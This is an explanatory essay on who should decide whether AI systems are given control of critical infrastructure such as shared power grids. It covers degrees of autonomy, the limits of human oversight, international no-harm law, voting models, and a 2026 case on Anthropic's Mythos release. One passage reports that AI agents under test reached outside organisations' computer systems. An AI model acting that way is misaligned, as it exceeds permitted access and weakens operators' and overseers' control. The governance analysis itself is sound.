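# Who should decide whether AI systems are given control of critical infrastructure?

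## What is decided when an AI system is put in control of infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, payments, transport and communications. Official definitions differ more in wording than in substance. European Union law describes it as assets and systems essential to vital societal functions, and a 2022 EU directive names eleven sectors, including energy, drinking water, banking, space and food, according to Sharma and Pursiainen's *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026). In the United States, one test for adding a sector to the official list is whether its disruption would have debilitating effects on security, the economy, public health or safety, according to the policy group ARI (2026).

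Companies that run critical infrastructure have automated parts of it for decades. AI systems that learn from data, and lately AI agents that carry out actions on their own, can now take over decisions that control room engineers used to make. A wrong decision by an AI system may harm people in another country who had no part in choosing it. The choice to give AI this control could be made by the company that builds it, the government of the country where the infrastructure is, or several states together. Who should make it depends on what exactly is being decided.

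Suppose a company, the operator, runs one country's high-voltage electricity network, and several of its lines cross into a neighbouring country's network. To keep the grid in balance, the operator buys an AI system from a developer, the company that builds the AI model. The country with the control room is the host state. The neighbour is an affected state, because its people would suffer if the system failed or if someone switched it off at a bad moment.

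Grids store little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. On an alternating-current network, all the large generators turn in step, at 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. When people draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow and this frequency falls. It rises when people draw less. Control-room staff, called dispatchers, forecast demand, schedule power stations, hold some capacity in reserve, and tell stations to raise or lower output when conditions differ from the plan. They must also keep lines from overheating, keep the voltage within its range, and leave enough slack for the grid to survive the sudden loss of a large station. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on fitting generative AI into such settings, treats these conditions as invariants, which operators must meet at every moment, not just on average. In the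 example, the two countries share one frequency. If the AI system holds too little in reserve, power flows in from the neighbour within seconds, and a large enough error can bring down both networks.

Operational control is the power to change how infrastructure runs, such as by opening a breaker, setting a pump or routing a payment. It is exercised through operational technology, the programmable devices that sense or alter the physical world. Engineers often picture these devices as a stack, with sensors and switches at the bottom, then small controllers that regulate one machine, then the supervisory screens for a process or a whole site, and the ordinary office network on top. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight US and foreign partner agencies,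 places predictive models mostly in the operational layers and large language models mostly in the office. A language model that drafts maintenance reports has no operational control, but a small model inside a controller that shifts load from one machine to another has some, even though it does not run the grid.

### Degrees of control

For the balancing system, the steps between drafting reports and running the grid look like this.

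| Degree | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends raising output at a hydropower station | A dispatcher decides and sends the order |
| Action on approval | Prepares the order and waits | A dispatcher confirms or rejects it |
| Supervised action | Sends the order itself | A dispatcher watches and can stop or reverse it |
| Action within fixed limits | Sends orders with nobody watching each one, inside a set range of output | Engineers set the range beforehand and review the results |
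| Control over the limits | Sends orders and can widen its own range, for instance by drawing on the neighbour's reserves | Managers set general aims and learn of changes afterwards |

Researchers divide the scale of autonomy slightly differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also has five, nicknamed from "hands on" to "mind off". Sharma and Pursiainen have four modes of oversight. Even in the most automated mode, the system works within safety limits that people set in advance, and the scheme does not cover control over those limits.

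All three works treat autonomy as something people grant, and the first two explicitly separate it from the system's capability. A model able to balance a continental grid may have permission only to write forecasts, while a mediocre one may, through carelessness, have permission to trip breakers. Test scores therefore cannot settle how much control a system should have, so someone has to decide and be accountable for the decision.

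The dispatcher's role changes most in the step from action on approval to supervised action. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that a person's consent is part of the decision when the AI needs approval, whereas a supervisor can only override what the machine has already begun. If the AI acts within fixed limits, human judgement comes earlier, when engineers write those limits. An AI that also controls the limits removes that safeguard too. The CISA guidance discusses a similar case, AI that updates control logic while the plant is running, and recommends safety thresholds, independent sensor readings and defined points at which a person must step in.

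An operator can give AI different degrees of control over different grid tasks. Sharma and Pursiainen would automate millisecond-scale load balancing, because people are physically too slow for it, but would require approval before a system restores service after an outage. In a crisis, they want people to set the goals and limits. "Giving AI control of the grid" therefore covers many separate grants of control, some of them fairly harmless.

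### The parts of the deployment decision

The deployment decision is the choice to use a given AI system in a given place with given permissions. It has five parts, which different parties decide at different times.

When a developer releases a model, it chooses the customers, the terms, and whether the model runs on the customers' machines or only on the developer's. A grid company has little say at this stage unless it builds a system in house. The CISA guidance lists that option alongside buying a finished product and paying a vendor to adapt one.

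Formally, the operator decides whether to connect an AI model to the grid. But equipment makers have begun to build AI into the devices they sell, including models that predict changes in grid frequency, and some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. An operator can then introduce an AI system just by replacing an old controller. CISA therefore advises operators to require suppliers to disclose any embedded AI, and to send data out of the control network instead of giving the AI system persistent access to it.

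The operator also grants the permissions, under whatever conditions the host state's law attaches. The voluntary CISA guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and holds that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in operational technology. Regulators may not know what operators have allowed. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every AI use in their operations, as Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports. The commission also asked for the utilities' AI policies, to judge whether they were adequate.

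An update reopens all of these decisions, because the new version may behave differently from the one the operator tested. But without updates, a model loses accuracy as the grid changes and the developer's training data no longer matches it. An operator that hosts the system can try the new version on test equipment first. If the developer hosts it, the operator's control over when updates happen depends largely on the contract.

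Several parties can withdraw a system. The operator can switch it off if the contract and equipment allow it, and the CISA guidance urges operators to secure that right when they buy. The host state can order a shutdown on its territory. The developer can end the service or go bankrupt. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, asks what operators would do if an AI application vanished overnight in a market correction. The developer's home government may also play a part. In its passage on data, the CISA guidance says foreign suppliers may have to follow their own government's directions against a customer's interests.

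The affected state controls none of the five parts of the decision. Any influence it has comes through agreements between grid companies, treaties, or shared membership of a body such as the EU.

### How far AI already runs infrastructure

In 2024, newer kinds of AI had hardly been given any control of infrastructure. For *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed US government reports and research on finance, water and energy before a June 2024 workshop, and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology. Operators were considering using AI to control energy systems in real time with humans in the loop, but even older forms of AI had been adopted only to a limited extent, and nobody could tell how many organisations used which kinds of AI.

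In most of the well-described cases since then, AI systems still only advise. On 30 July 2025, hours after a typhoon struck the coast of Zhejiang province, a dispatcher at the State Grid company in Jiaxing used a system called Qihang to help deal with a line fault. The company calls Qihang its virtual chief dispatcher, but China Daily (2025) describes it as a tool that supports the dispatcher's decisions. The American utility Duke Energy uses AI agents to prepare studies of new grid connections. Amazon's cloud business, which sells the service, says this has cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, Duke's engineers make all the final decisions. The US Energy Department funds tools to support grid operators in real time, as Larson reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026),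 and one of its national laboratories is trying out such tools with Amazon in a test control centre.

Signs of a move towards AI control are clearer in China. In July 2026 the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched an AI platform for a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. The platform handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading, according to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026). The company says it shortened one planning task from an hour or two to about ten minutes. "Handles dispatch" could mean that the platform drafts a schedule or that it issues one, which would give it more control.

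Virtual power plants go further. These platforms pool many small resources, such as car chargers and factory loads, and control them as if they were one power station. China's virtual power plants had a combined adjustable capacity of 20.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026. In Chengdu, once the charging stations join such a platform, AI is to schedule when cars charge and when they feed power back, within the range and battery level that each owner sets. It would control only a very small part of the grid. Dialogue Earth, citing state media, reports that AI in several provinces also dispatches power from batteries at data centres and steers customers away from peak hours. These reports come largely from companies and state outlets that want to show success, so their capacity figures are more trustworthy than their praise for the systems.

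Lee, who heads the industrial security firm Dragos, says early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and some are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms. Dragos sells monitoring for such sites, which gives Lee a reason to stress the danger, but the Chinese cases fit the same pattern, in which AI gains real control first over small, scattered equipment, where one mistake does little damage. None of these examples involves an AI system balancing a national grid by itself.

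### Dependence before control

An operator can come to depend on an AI system that has no formal control. If dispatchers have followed a model's forecasts for five years and the company has let its own forecasters go, the model influences every order even though it sends none. *Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December 2026, is about this broader kind of dependence.

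Their main finding is that AI is becoming essential to running American power, transport and communications faster than anyone is learning to guard against its failures. AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications lines. They expect that as AI displaces workers, people will have fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. They therefore want safeguards now, before AI spreads so far through these systems that problems become difficult and prohibitively expensive to undo.

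This is partly a forecast. The Carnegie paper's best evidence is that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet bit by bit in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. No single connection looked momentous. A sceptic can fairly answer that utilities kept the lights on regardless, and that few of them would give up the savings the internet brought. But their reluctance to give up those savings supports the point that such steps are hard to reverse. If the paper is right, the power to withdraw an AI system loses value every year that nobody uses it, and whoever grants the early permissions decides more than they appear to.

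### Why a person in the loop may not be in control

The usual reply to such worries is that a human stays in charge, and European law requires that people be able to oversee AI in these roles. How much this oversight protects anyone depends on what the dispatcher can do in practice.

Speed is the first obstacle to human supervision. CISA guidance warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. A dispatcher supervising a system that issues orders every few seconds mostly learns what it has done after the fact. False alarms and a steady stream of alerts wear down the dispatcher's attention, and there may be little information for judging the system's decisions. One expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had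 read, what it had done and why.

Crises weaken AI systems and the people working with them at the same time. Sharma and Pursiainen observe that AI tends to fail when events go beyond its training data, and that the same events put people under stress, narrow their attention and bring out their biases. They still want people involved, because people are better at interpreting unfamiliar situations and improvising. But improvising takes practice, and heavy reliance on AI erodes the manual skills that staff would need during an outage.

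*The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, an opinion article in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, distinguishes human override, which lets a person stop the machine, from operational fallback, which lets the organisation still do its job afterwards. An operator may be able to stop an AI system but not work without it, if procedures assume that the AI's analysis is always there and nobody has balanced the grid by hand for years. The article proposes drills with part of the AI unavailable, and permissions that shrink in steps as confidence falls. The system first loses the power to act, then its recommendations become advisory, and finally staff work from the raw data. The article also calls for evidence before anyone hands authority back.

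Power grids already use automation without a person in the loop. Protection equipment disconnects a faulty line far faster than a person could approve the action, and people accept this because engineers can check the equipment's fixed rules in advance. *Assured autonomy* would extend this approach to AI, with learned models helping to forecast and explain while a deterministic layer enforces the physical limits. A grid designed this way could be safe with nobody supervising each order. But the control that the public thinks dispatchers have would then lie with whoever approved the limits months earlier.

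The neighbouring country has a stake in the fallback as well as in the limits on the AI system. If a dispatcher stops the system and cannot balance the grid without it, the shortfall crosses the border just as it would after a fault.

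## Arguments for one decider and for several

International law already covers part of the question. Under what lawyers call the no-harm rule, a state may permit dangerous activities on its own territory, but it must take care that they do not seriously harm people in other states. The classic case concerned a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes drifted into Washington State. Canada and the United States took the matter to an arbitral tribunal, which in 1938 awarded $78,000 for the harm done between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law. In 1941, ruling on future harm, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, so that fumes injure another state's land or people, when the case is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing.

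A country worried about its neighbour's AI system has no injury to prove yet. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, addresses the stage before harm occurs in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The 19 articles set out what a state must do before it lets a hazardous activity begin.

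If an AI system balances a grid shared by two countries, the articles require the host state to authorise it before it starts and again before any major change. The commentary counts the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity as a major change, so the rule would also apply to a grid that has run for decades. The host state must first assess what harm might cross the border. The risks covered include a small chance of disaster and a high chance of significant harm. If the assessment shows such a risk, the host state must notify the neighbour, share the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding. Either state can then ask for consultations on how to prevent the harm. A neighbour that has not been notified but has reasonable grounds for concern can demand an explanation and then talks. During those talks it can ask the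 host state to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

The neighbour cannot forbid the system. If the talks fail, the host state may go ahead, though it must still take the neighbour's interests into account. According to the commentary, a state could otherwise stall the talks in bad faith and so hold a veto in practice. Pemmaraju (2023), who prepared the drafts as the Commission's Special Rapporteur, confirms in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the host state has no duty to obtain consent. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) took the same view in 2010. It found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties under a treaty with Argentina by authorising pulp mills on a river the two countries share without first informing Argentina. The court treated a declaration of the breach as remedy enough,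 and held that Argentina had no veto and that Uruguay could proceed at its own risk.

These procedures have a weaker legal basis than the underlying duty to prevent harm. The UN General Assembly only took note of the articles, and as of July 2015 states had concluded no treaty based on them, according to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*. The duty to prevent harm belongs to customary law, which binds states without a treaty because they have long acted on it as law. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the ICJ identified a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system, as Mayer (2026) explains in *The ICJ’s application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*. The General Assembly has since called on all states to meet the obligations the court identified, the United Nations reported.

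The articles also fit AI imperfectly. They cover only harm caused through physical consequences, because the Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policy. They probably cover a blackout that spreads along shared power lines, but probably not an AI system that freezes another country's payments, even though the freeze could do as much damage.

One draft of the articles presumed that a state knows the risks of what happens on its territory. Developing countries objected, with the gas disaster at Bhopal in mind, where an American company controlled the chemical plant and India suffered the harm. A host state that buys an AI system from a foreign developer is in much the same position, because it has the legal duty to assess a risk that the developer understands better.

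Existing law therefore leaves the decision with the host state, after it has consulted its neighbours. Some of the arguments below are for giving the neighbours a greater say, and others are for letting the host state, or the developer, decide without consulting them.

### The case for one decider

After a blackout caused by an AI system that balances the power grid, voters and courts can hold someone responsible only if they know who approved the system. A decider who expects to be held responsible also takes more care. When ten governments approve a system together, each can blame the other nine. A former OECD chief of staff repeats the adage that "when everyone is in charge, no one is" in an IPS Journal article about the UN Security Council's 2026 debate on AI.

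But a single decider may answer to the wrong people, since the host government worries about its own voters and those in a neighbouring state cannot remove it. Defenders of a single decider can point to the Commission's fifteenth article, which would open the host state's courts to injured foreigners on the same terms as its own citizens. That helps people only after the harm, and only if the host state's law gives anyone much to claim. A joint review can also end with one authority's signature, so the need for accountability is a good reason to have one named signatory but a poor reason to keep other states from examining the system first.

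Speed matters because developers replace their models often. Goldstein writes in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* (2026), an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that leading companies release powerful new models every few months. If each new version required a six-month wait for the neighbour's reply, the operator might receive permission for a model that its developer had already retired. Delaying a security fix that long could do more harm than rushing it.

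However, the most urgent decisions are usually decisions to stop or restrict a system, and states need not use the same procedure for stopping a system as for starting one. One operator could hold the emergency switch while several states control the first approval. States can also move quickly when they want to: the former OECD official recalls how fast they set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. But founding a body once is easier than approving updates every month. A shared procedure would have to specify in advance which updates need a full review and which need only a notice, and its speed would depend mostly on which updates needed a full review.

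Even when nothing is urgent, delay does harm if an AI system would prevent blackouts, because every month of review exposes people to blackouts it would have stopped, though nobody can tell afterwards which ones. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the system is better than the dispatchers, which is what the review is meant to find out. A defender of quick decisions may answer that only using the system can settle this. Giving the system partial control is a way around the dispute. It can advise dispatchers during the review, so that the grid gains some of the benefit and the reviewers see how it performs on real days. Waiting for full control is then likely to do much harm only where people are too slow to act on advice.

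Technical knowledge seems to favour the developer as decider, since a sound judgement requires knowing how the model behaves and developers know this best. Fiona Phillips of the firm Marks & Clerk says in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that governments lack the developers' expertise and their awareness of what goes on inside the models. She sees this as a worrying imbalance of power. Goldstein treats it as a reason for the companies to act, arguing that only they can contain the risks they are creating and that they should agree on common tests and security practices without waiting for Washington.

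Developers do not know everything that matters here, though. The operator knows how the grid behaves on a stormy evening, and the neighbour knows which of its own lines would fail first. The Commission's commentary notes that a state affected by a hazardous activity may know better than anyone which features of the activity could hurt it. Someone who favours a single decider can reply that the others are free to send in what they know, but a developer that decides alone can ignore what it receives. Goldstein also complains that the industry may "grade its own homework" at present.

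Secrecy is a more practical worry. To judge the balancing system properly, reviewers need to know how it connects to breakers and power stations, and an attacker would want the same information. Sharing it with more governments makes a leak more likely, and one of those governments may be the attacker. The articles allow for this by letting a state withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets.

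An affected state cannot assess a risk without information about it, and an operator can use secrecy to hide mistakes as well as weaknesses. The articles therefore ask the withholding state to provide as much information as it can in good faith, including the type and extent of the harm that others may face. That may be enough for a shared grid, where the neighbour needs to know how many megawatts could be lost, how fast, and what the dispatchers would do next, but doesn't need the network diagrams. The compromise works less well for the AI model itself, since evidence that the system will stay within its limits may lie in test results that the developer wants to keep private.

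The sovereignty argument is that each government should decide for its own grid. A government answers to its people for the electricity supply, has legal authority over the companies that run the grid, and will have to deal with the consequences of doing without AI, which foreign reviewers will not. These premises are true, but grids can cross borders. Two countries that share one frequency each run part of a single system, so one country's mistakes can endanger the other. A defender of sovereignty can answer that the neighbour chose to connect, benefits from the connection, and exposes the host state to its own mistakes. But the neighbour agreed to connect to a grid that people ran. If the host state gives AI control, it is hard to read that consent as covering the new risk.

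Rivalry between states strengthens the case for letting each state decide alone. A hostile government might want its neighbour's grid to stay expensive or fragile, and with a veto it could keep the grid that way while claiming to worry about safety. Vetoes in the UN Security Council show how easily a state can defend a national interest in the language of the common good. This is a strong argument against giving every state a veto, but states can share a decision without vetoes. The OECD Working Group on Bribery, for example, approves its country assessments by "consensus minus one", so one objector cannot block them. Even without a veto, a rival could use the review to cause delay or to learn about the grid, so the host state has good reason to care who sits on the panel as well as how it votes.

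### The case for several deciders

People ought to have some say over serious risks that others impose on them. An AI system on a grid shared with a neighbouring state imposes such a risk on that state's people, who have no vote in the host state. If both statements are true, the host state should not decide as though only its own citizens mattered.

The usual objection is that states impose risks on each other all the time, with dams, reactors and chemical works, and would build very little if each project needed every neighbour's consent. The Commission partly answers this by treating effects below "significant" harm as tolerable. But a "say" could also mean either a hearing or a vote. A right to a hearing follows fairly directly from the two premises, while a right to vote needs something more, such as harm too grave for money to repair. A blackout long enough to shut down hospitals and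 water pumps would meet that condition, but an hour's loss of power in a few towns would not.

Some legislators extend the argument to countries that share no grid with anyone. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, says that countries without major AI laboratories are building AI into their critical infrastructure with no say over how companies design or release it. By 23 November 2026, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly told the Security Council in September that a democratic approach to AI could not leave the biggest choices to San Francisco's laboratories. Still, these countries can decide whether to buy the systems, while a country on a shared grid cannot decide what its neighbour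 buys. Their complaint is about release, the one part of the deployment decision that buyers cannot influence. It is strongest where there are few suppliers and all offer the same terms.

A developer that judges its own system has a conflict of interest, even if it is entirely honest about the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a contract is worth 30 million dollars in total, including 10 million to the developer, and that the system has a 1% chance of causing 5 billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 50 million, which exceeds the contract's total value, so society as a whole would be better off without it. But if the developer would go bankrupt after losing 500 million, its own expected loss is only 5 million, less than the 10 million it would gain, so it can still want to sign.

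Developers have reputations to protect, and some have been frank about their failures. Biometric Update and the International Bar Association both report that in 2026 several companies disclosed that AI agents under test had reached outside organisations' computer systems. Goldstein adds that none of the big companies wants to be responsible for a disaster. This makes them better judges than a cynic would expect, but it gives them no reason to count losses that others will bear. Biometric Update also reports that their safeguards have neither consistent standards nor independent oversight.

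A single independent regulator would remove this conflict. Several states would need to share the decision only if the regulator also had a stake, which it may. The host government may own the grid company or want the developer to build data centres in the country. It also gains from cheaper electricity, while some of the risk falls on other countries.

Simultaneous failure is a risk whatever anyone's motives are. If many operators buy the same model, they all get the same hidden faults, and one bad update or unusual input could trigger a fault everywhere. Suppose ten grids each have an AI system that fails one year in a hundred. If the systems are unrelated, two or more fail in the same year about four times in a thousand years. If all ten run one model with one fault, they can fail together ten times in a thousand years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a grid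 normally recovers with help from its neighbours, and in the second case the neighbours are down too. No national regulator would notice the problem by looking at its own grid, where the system appears just as safe either way.

This argument is an inference from how software behaves, not from any record of AI-run grids collapsing together. Joint approval could also produce the uniformity it is supposed to guard against, because operators would tend to choose the one model on the approved list, whereas ten governments choosing separately might choose differently. The reply is that separate choices give variety only by luck, while a joint body could limit how much of a shared grid any one model controls, which no single state can do. A joint body that approved models without counting how many operators used each one would make the problem worse.

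Concentrated power is a danger even if every system works perfectly. A company that could stop the power or payments of many countries could coerce them, and so could a government able to give that company orders. Few companies build the strongest models, and Goldstein describes them as rivalling nation states in their influence on security. On these premises, a company or country that made the deployment decision alone could gain power that others could not easily take back.

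But an international body that licensed AI would also concentrate power, and a few strong governments might run it. A body that can only refuse permission cannot cut off anyone's electricity, but one that can order a system's withdrawal comes closer to having that power, particularly where operators have forgotten how to work without the system. Sharing decisions does not restrain the strongest members either. The United States withdrew from the OECD's 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax, and the former OECD official says the effort then fell apart. Concerns about concentrated power are therefore a reason to share the approval of AI systems but let many separate organisations run them.

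A host state that decides alone can give a foreign supplier's AI system control of its infrastructure, but it may not control when that system is withdrawn. Withdrawal is the main problem with depending on a foreign supplier, because an operator that cannot quickly replace the system is exposed to any decision that could end its supply, including one by the supplier's home government. In June 2026, for example, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users.

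A state that depends on a foreign AI supplier can take precautions without sharing decisions. It can insist on a model that runs on its own machines, keep its dispatchers in practice, or buy from a domestic supplier. These are good precautions, and many states should probably take them first. But they cost money, and a small country may find that it has no domestic supplier and that the best models run only on the developer's computers. Such a country can protect itself only if the supplier's home state promises not to cut it off without notice. A group of buyers might get that promise, which a single buyer rarely will. This argument would involve the developer's home state in the decision, whereas the others would involve neighboring states.

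### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every party sincerely wants the best for all, so that there are no conflicts of interest or rivalry, letting each party act alone can lead to harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take an action that affects everyone, and does so if they independently judge it good on balance. Some members will overrate the action and others will underrate it. Because one member is enough to take the action, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. The larger the group, the greater the chance that someone is optimistic enough to take a harmful action. Similarly, in an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

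Suppose five countries share one electrical frequency, and each could let the same AI system balance its part of the grid. If the system fails in any one country, all five suffer. Suppose also that the system's true value to the group is −1, meaning they would be better off without it. Each country's estimate of that value has its own error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a typical error is as large as the harm itself.

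A country approves the system if its estimate comes out above zero, which requires an error greater than +1. The probability of that is 0.16, so each country rejects the system with probability 0.84. All five reject it with probability 0.84⁵, or 0.42, so the probability that at least one approves it is 0.58. With ten countries, it would be 0.82.

Under majority voting, at least three of the five countries would have to make the same mistake. There are ten ways to choose three countries out of five, so the probability that exactly three make it is 10 × 0.16³ × 0.84², or about 0.03. The probability that four or five do adds almost nothing.

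If the true value is +1 instead, the system is good and the danger is that the group will reject it. Each country now wrongly rejects it with probability 0.16. Under a unanimity rule, one rejection is enough to block the system, and the probability of at least one is again 0.58. Bostrom and colleagues call this unilateral spoiling and say it is the same problem with the sign reversed. Their examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and vetoes in the Security Council.

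| Rule | Approves a bad system (true value −1) | Blocks a good system (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One named country decides for all | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Any one country can go ahead | 0.58 | 0.0001 |
| A majority of five decides | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| All five must agree | 0.0001 | 0.58 |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. Letting each state decide for itself sounds like having a single decider, but on a shared grid it means that any one of five can go ahead. The curse applies to that arrangement but not to one named country deciding for everybody. Such a country still errs five times as often as a majority does.

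The opposite bias, toward rejecting too many good systems, can appear inside a single country, since an AI system gets onto a grid only if a developer sells it, an operator connects it and the law allows it. The effect is weaker than the table suggests, because an operator needs only one willing developer and can try another if the first refuses.

Countries can also lift the curse without voting. They can pool their evidence before anyone judges whether to act, which works best if they can manage it. Alternatively, each country can set itself a higher threshold for acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this threshold for a case where the true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two parties, each should act only if it estimates the value above 0.54, and with four, only if it estimates the value above 1. They compare this to a sensible auction bidder offering less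 than the prize seems to be worth. This method should appeal to governments because none of them gives up any authority. But it works only if each government knows how many others could act and trusts them to hold back too, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such reasoning well in practice.

The main objection to this restraint comes from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a web forum, points out that much progress came from people who defied the consensus, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that reflexive conformity and the punishment of dissenters already discourage such people enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had followed their principle. But they answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that the curse could be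 real and still have done some good in times when other pressures held people back too much.

The objection still has some force for infrastructure, but it is weaker there because a lone dissenter usually puts other people at less risk than an operator who connects an untested system to a shared grid. The curse is also milder for actions that a group can undo, such as trials with narrow limits and a working fallback, so a country that wants to experiment with a few batteries has little need for its neighbours' votes. This reasoning does not cover an AI system that dispatchers can no longer replace.

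### Where the model fails

The figures for majority voting assume that the countries' errors are independent. Real regulators would probably share many errors, because they would read the same safety report from the developer and trust the same benchmark. If half of the variance in each country's error came from a source common to all five, the probability that at least one country approves the bad system would fall from 0.58 to 0.41, and the probability that a majority does would rise from 0.03 to 0.11. If the countries shared their errors entirely, all five would vote the same way, and every rule in the table would give 0.16.

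One reader of the forum essay illustrates the point with a population in which nine in ten people take their view of some topic from the same guru. Their agreement looks like broad support but is one opinion repeated. Approval by several states is therefore worth much more if some of them have tested the system themselves. If they all rely on a single developer's evidence, their joint decision is not much safer than a decision by one careful regulator.

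The model also assumes that the system has the same true value for every state, but states differ in what they want as well as in what they believe. Suppose the AI system is worth +6 to the host state and −1 to each of its four neighbours. The group would gain 2 overall, yet the neighbours would vote it down by four to one. If the system were worth only +2 to the host state, the group would lose 2 overall, but a host state deciding alone would still go ahead. Better information would not change either outcome, because each state has judged its own interests correctly.

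Unlike a vote, payment can distinguish the two cases. In the first, the host state could compensate each neighbour in full, or pay for equipment that protects them, and still come out ahead, but in the second it could not afford to. The Commission's articles leave room for such bargains. The factors that states should weigh include the importance of the activity to the host state, the harm it could do next door, and how much each side will contribute to the cost of prevention. They also include the standard that the affected state applies to its own similar activities, so a country that runs the same AI system under looser limits would have a poor case against its neighbour. However, a neighbour can exaggerate its fears to raise the price, and bargaining fails altogether with a hostile state that regards damage to the grid as a gain.

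A decision by vote still requires choosing who votes. A vote among those able to act is easy to organise, but Bostrom and colleagues give two reasons to include others. First, the action may affect millions of people who could never have taken it themselves. Second, a state may be unable to act because it judged the idea unwise and never developed it, so excluding that state biases the vote towards those who favour the action. A vote on AI among only the countries with leading laboratories would have both problems.

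They also give a reason to narrow it. In their example, five nations could each cool the planet by geoengineering, and four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting that nation help restrain the others seems unfair, and excluding it would give it a reason to accept the rule. Similarly, a country that wants a vote on its neighbour's AI system for a shared grid must put its own systems to the same vote.

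## The 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide

In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and then the United States government each decided alone who in the world could use one of the most capable AI models yet built. Their decisions concerned release and withdrawal, the first and last parts of the deployment decision, and nobody was proposing to let the model run a power grid. The case is therefore evidence of how a lone decider uses the power to withhold a system or take it away, but not of how well one would judge a system about to take control of equipment.

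### Anthropic's list

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure, for 27 years. Because attackers can use such a model to break into systems, as well as defenders to repair them, Anthropic gave it only to organisations it selected, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven partners, including Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, got it first, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

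Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 2 June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications providers. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The partners used the model to scan their code, write fixes and test their defences, none of which involved operating infrastructure.

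No law required Anthropic to ask anyone about the list. Anthropic knew the model best and had reason to hurry, because it expected other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months. But it described no way for a water company left off the list to appeal, or for that company's government to take part in the choice. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be better suited to such work in the medium term.

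The list also caused trouble with the White House. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account in which a White House official said Anthropic had given the administration the names of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and later disclosed that about 50 more already had it. According to this account, officials were considering sanctions on the company weeks before they acted.

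### A voluntary review that did not exist yet

On the day that Anthropic expanded its programme, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" after classified tests of its hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model, and can work with officials to choose the first trusted partners. One purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, and the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help.

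All of this was voluntary, and the order states that its section on new models authorises no compulsory licensing. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, and Anthropic released its next models seven days into that period.

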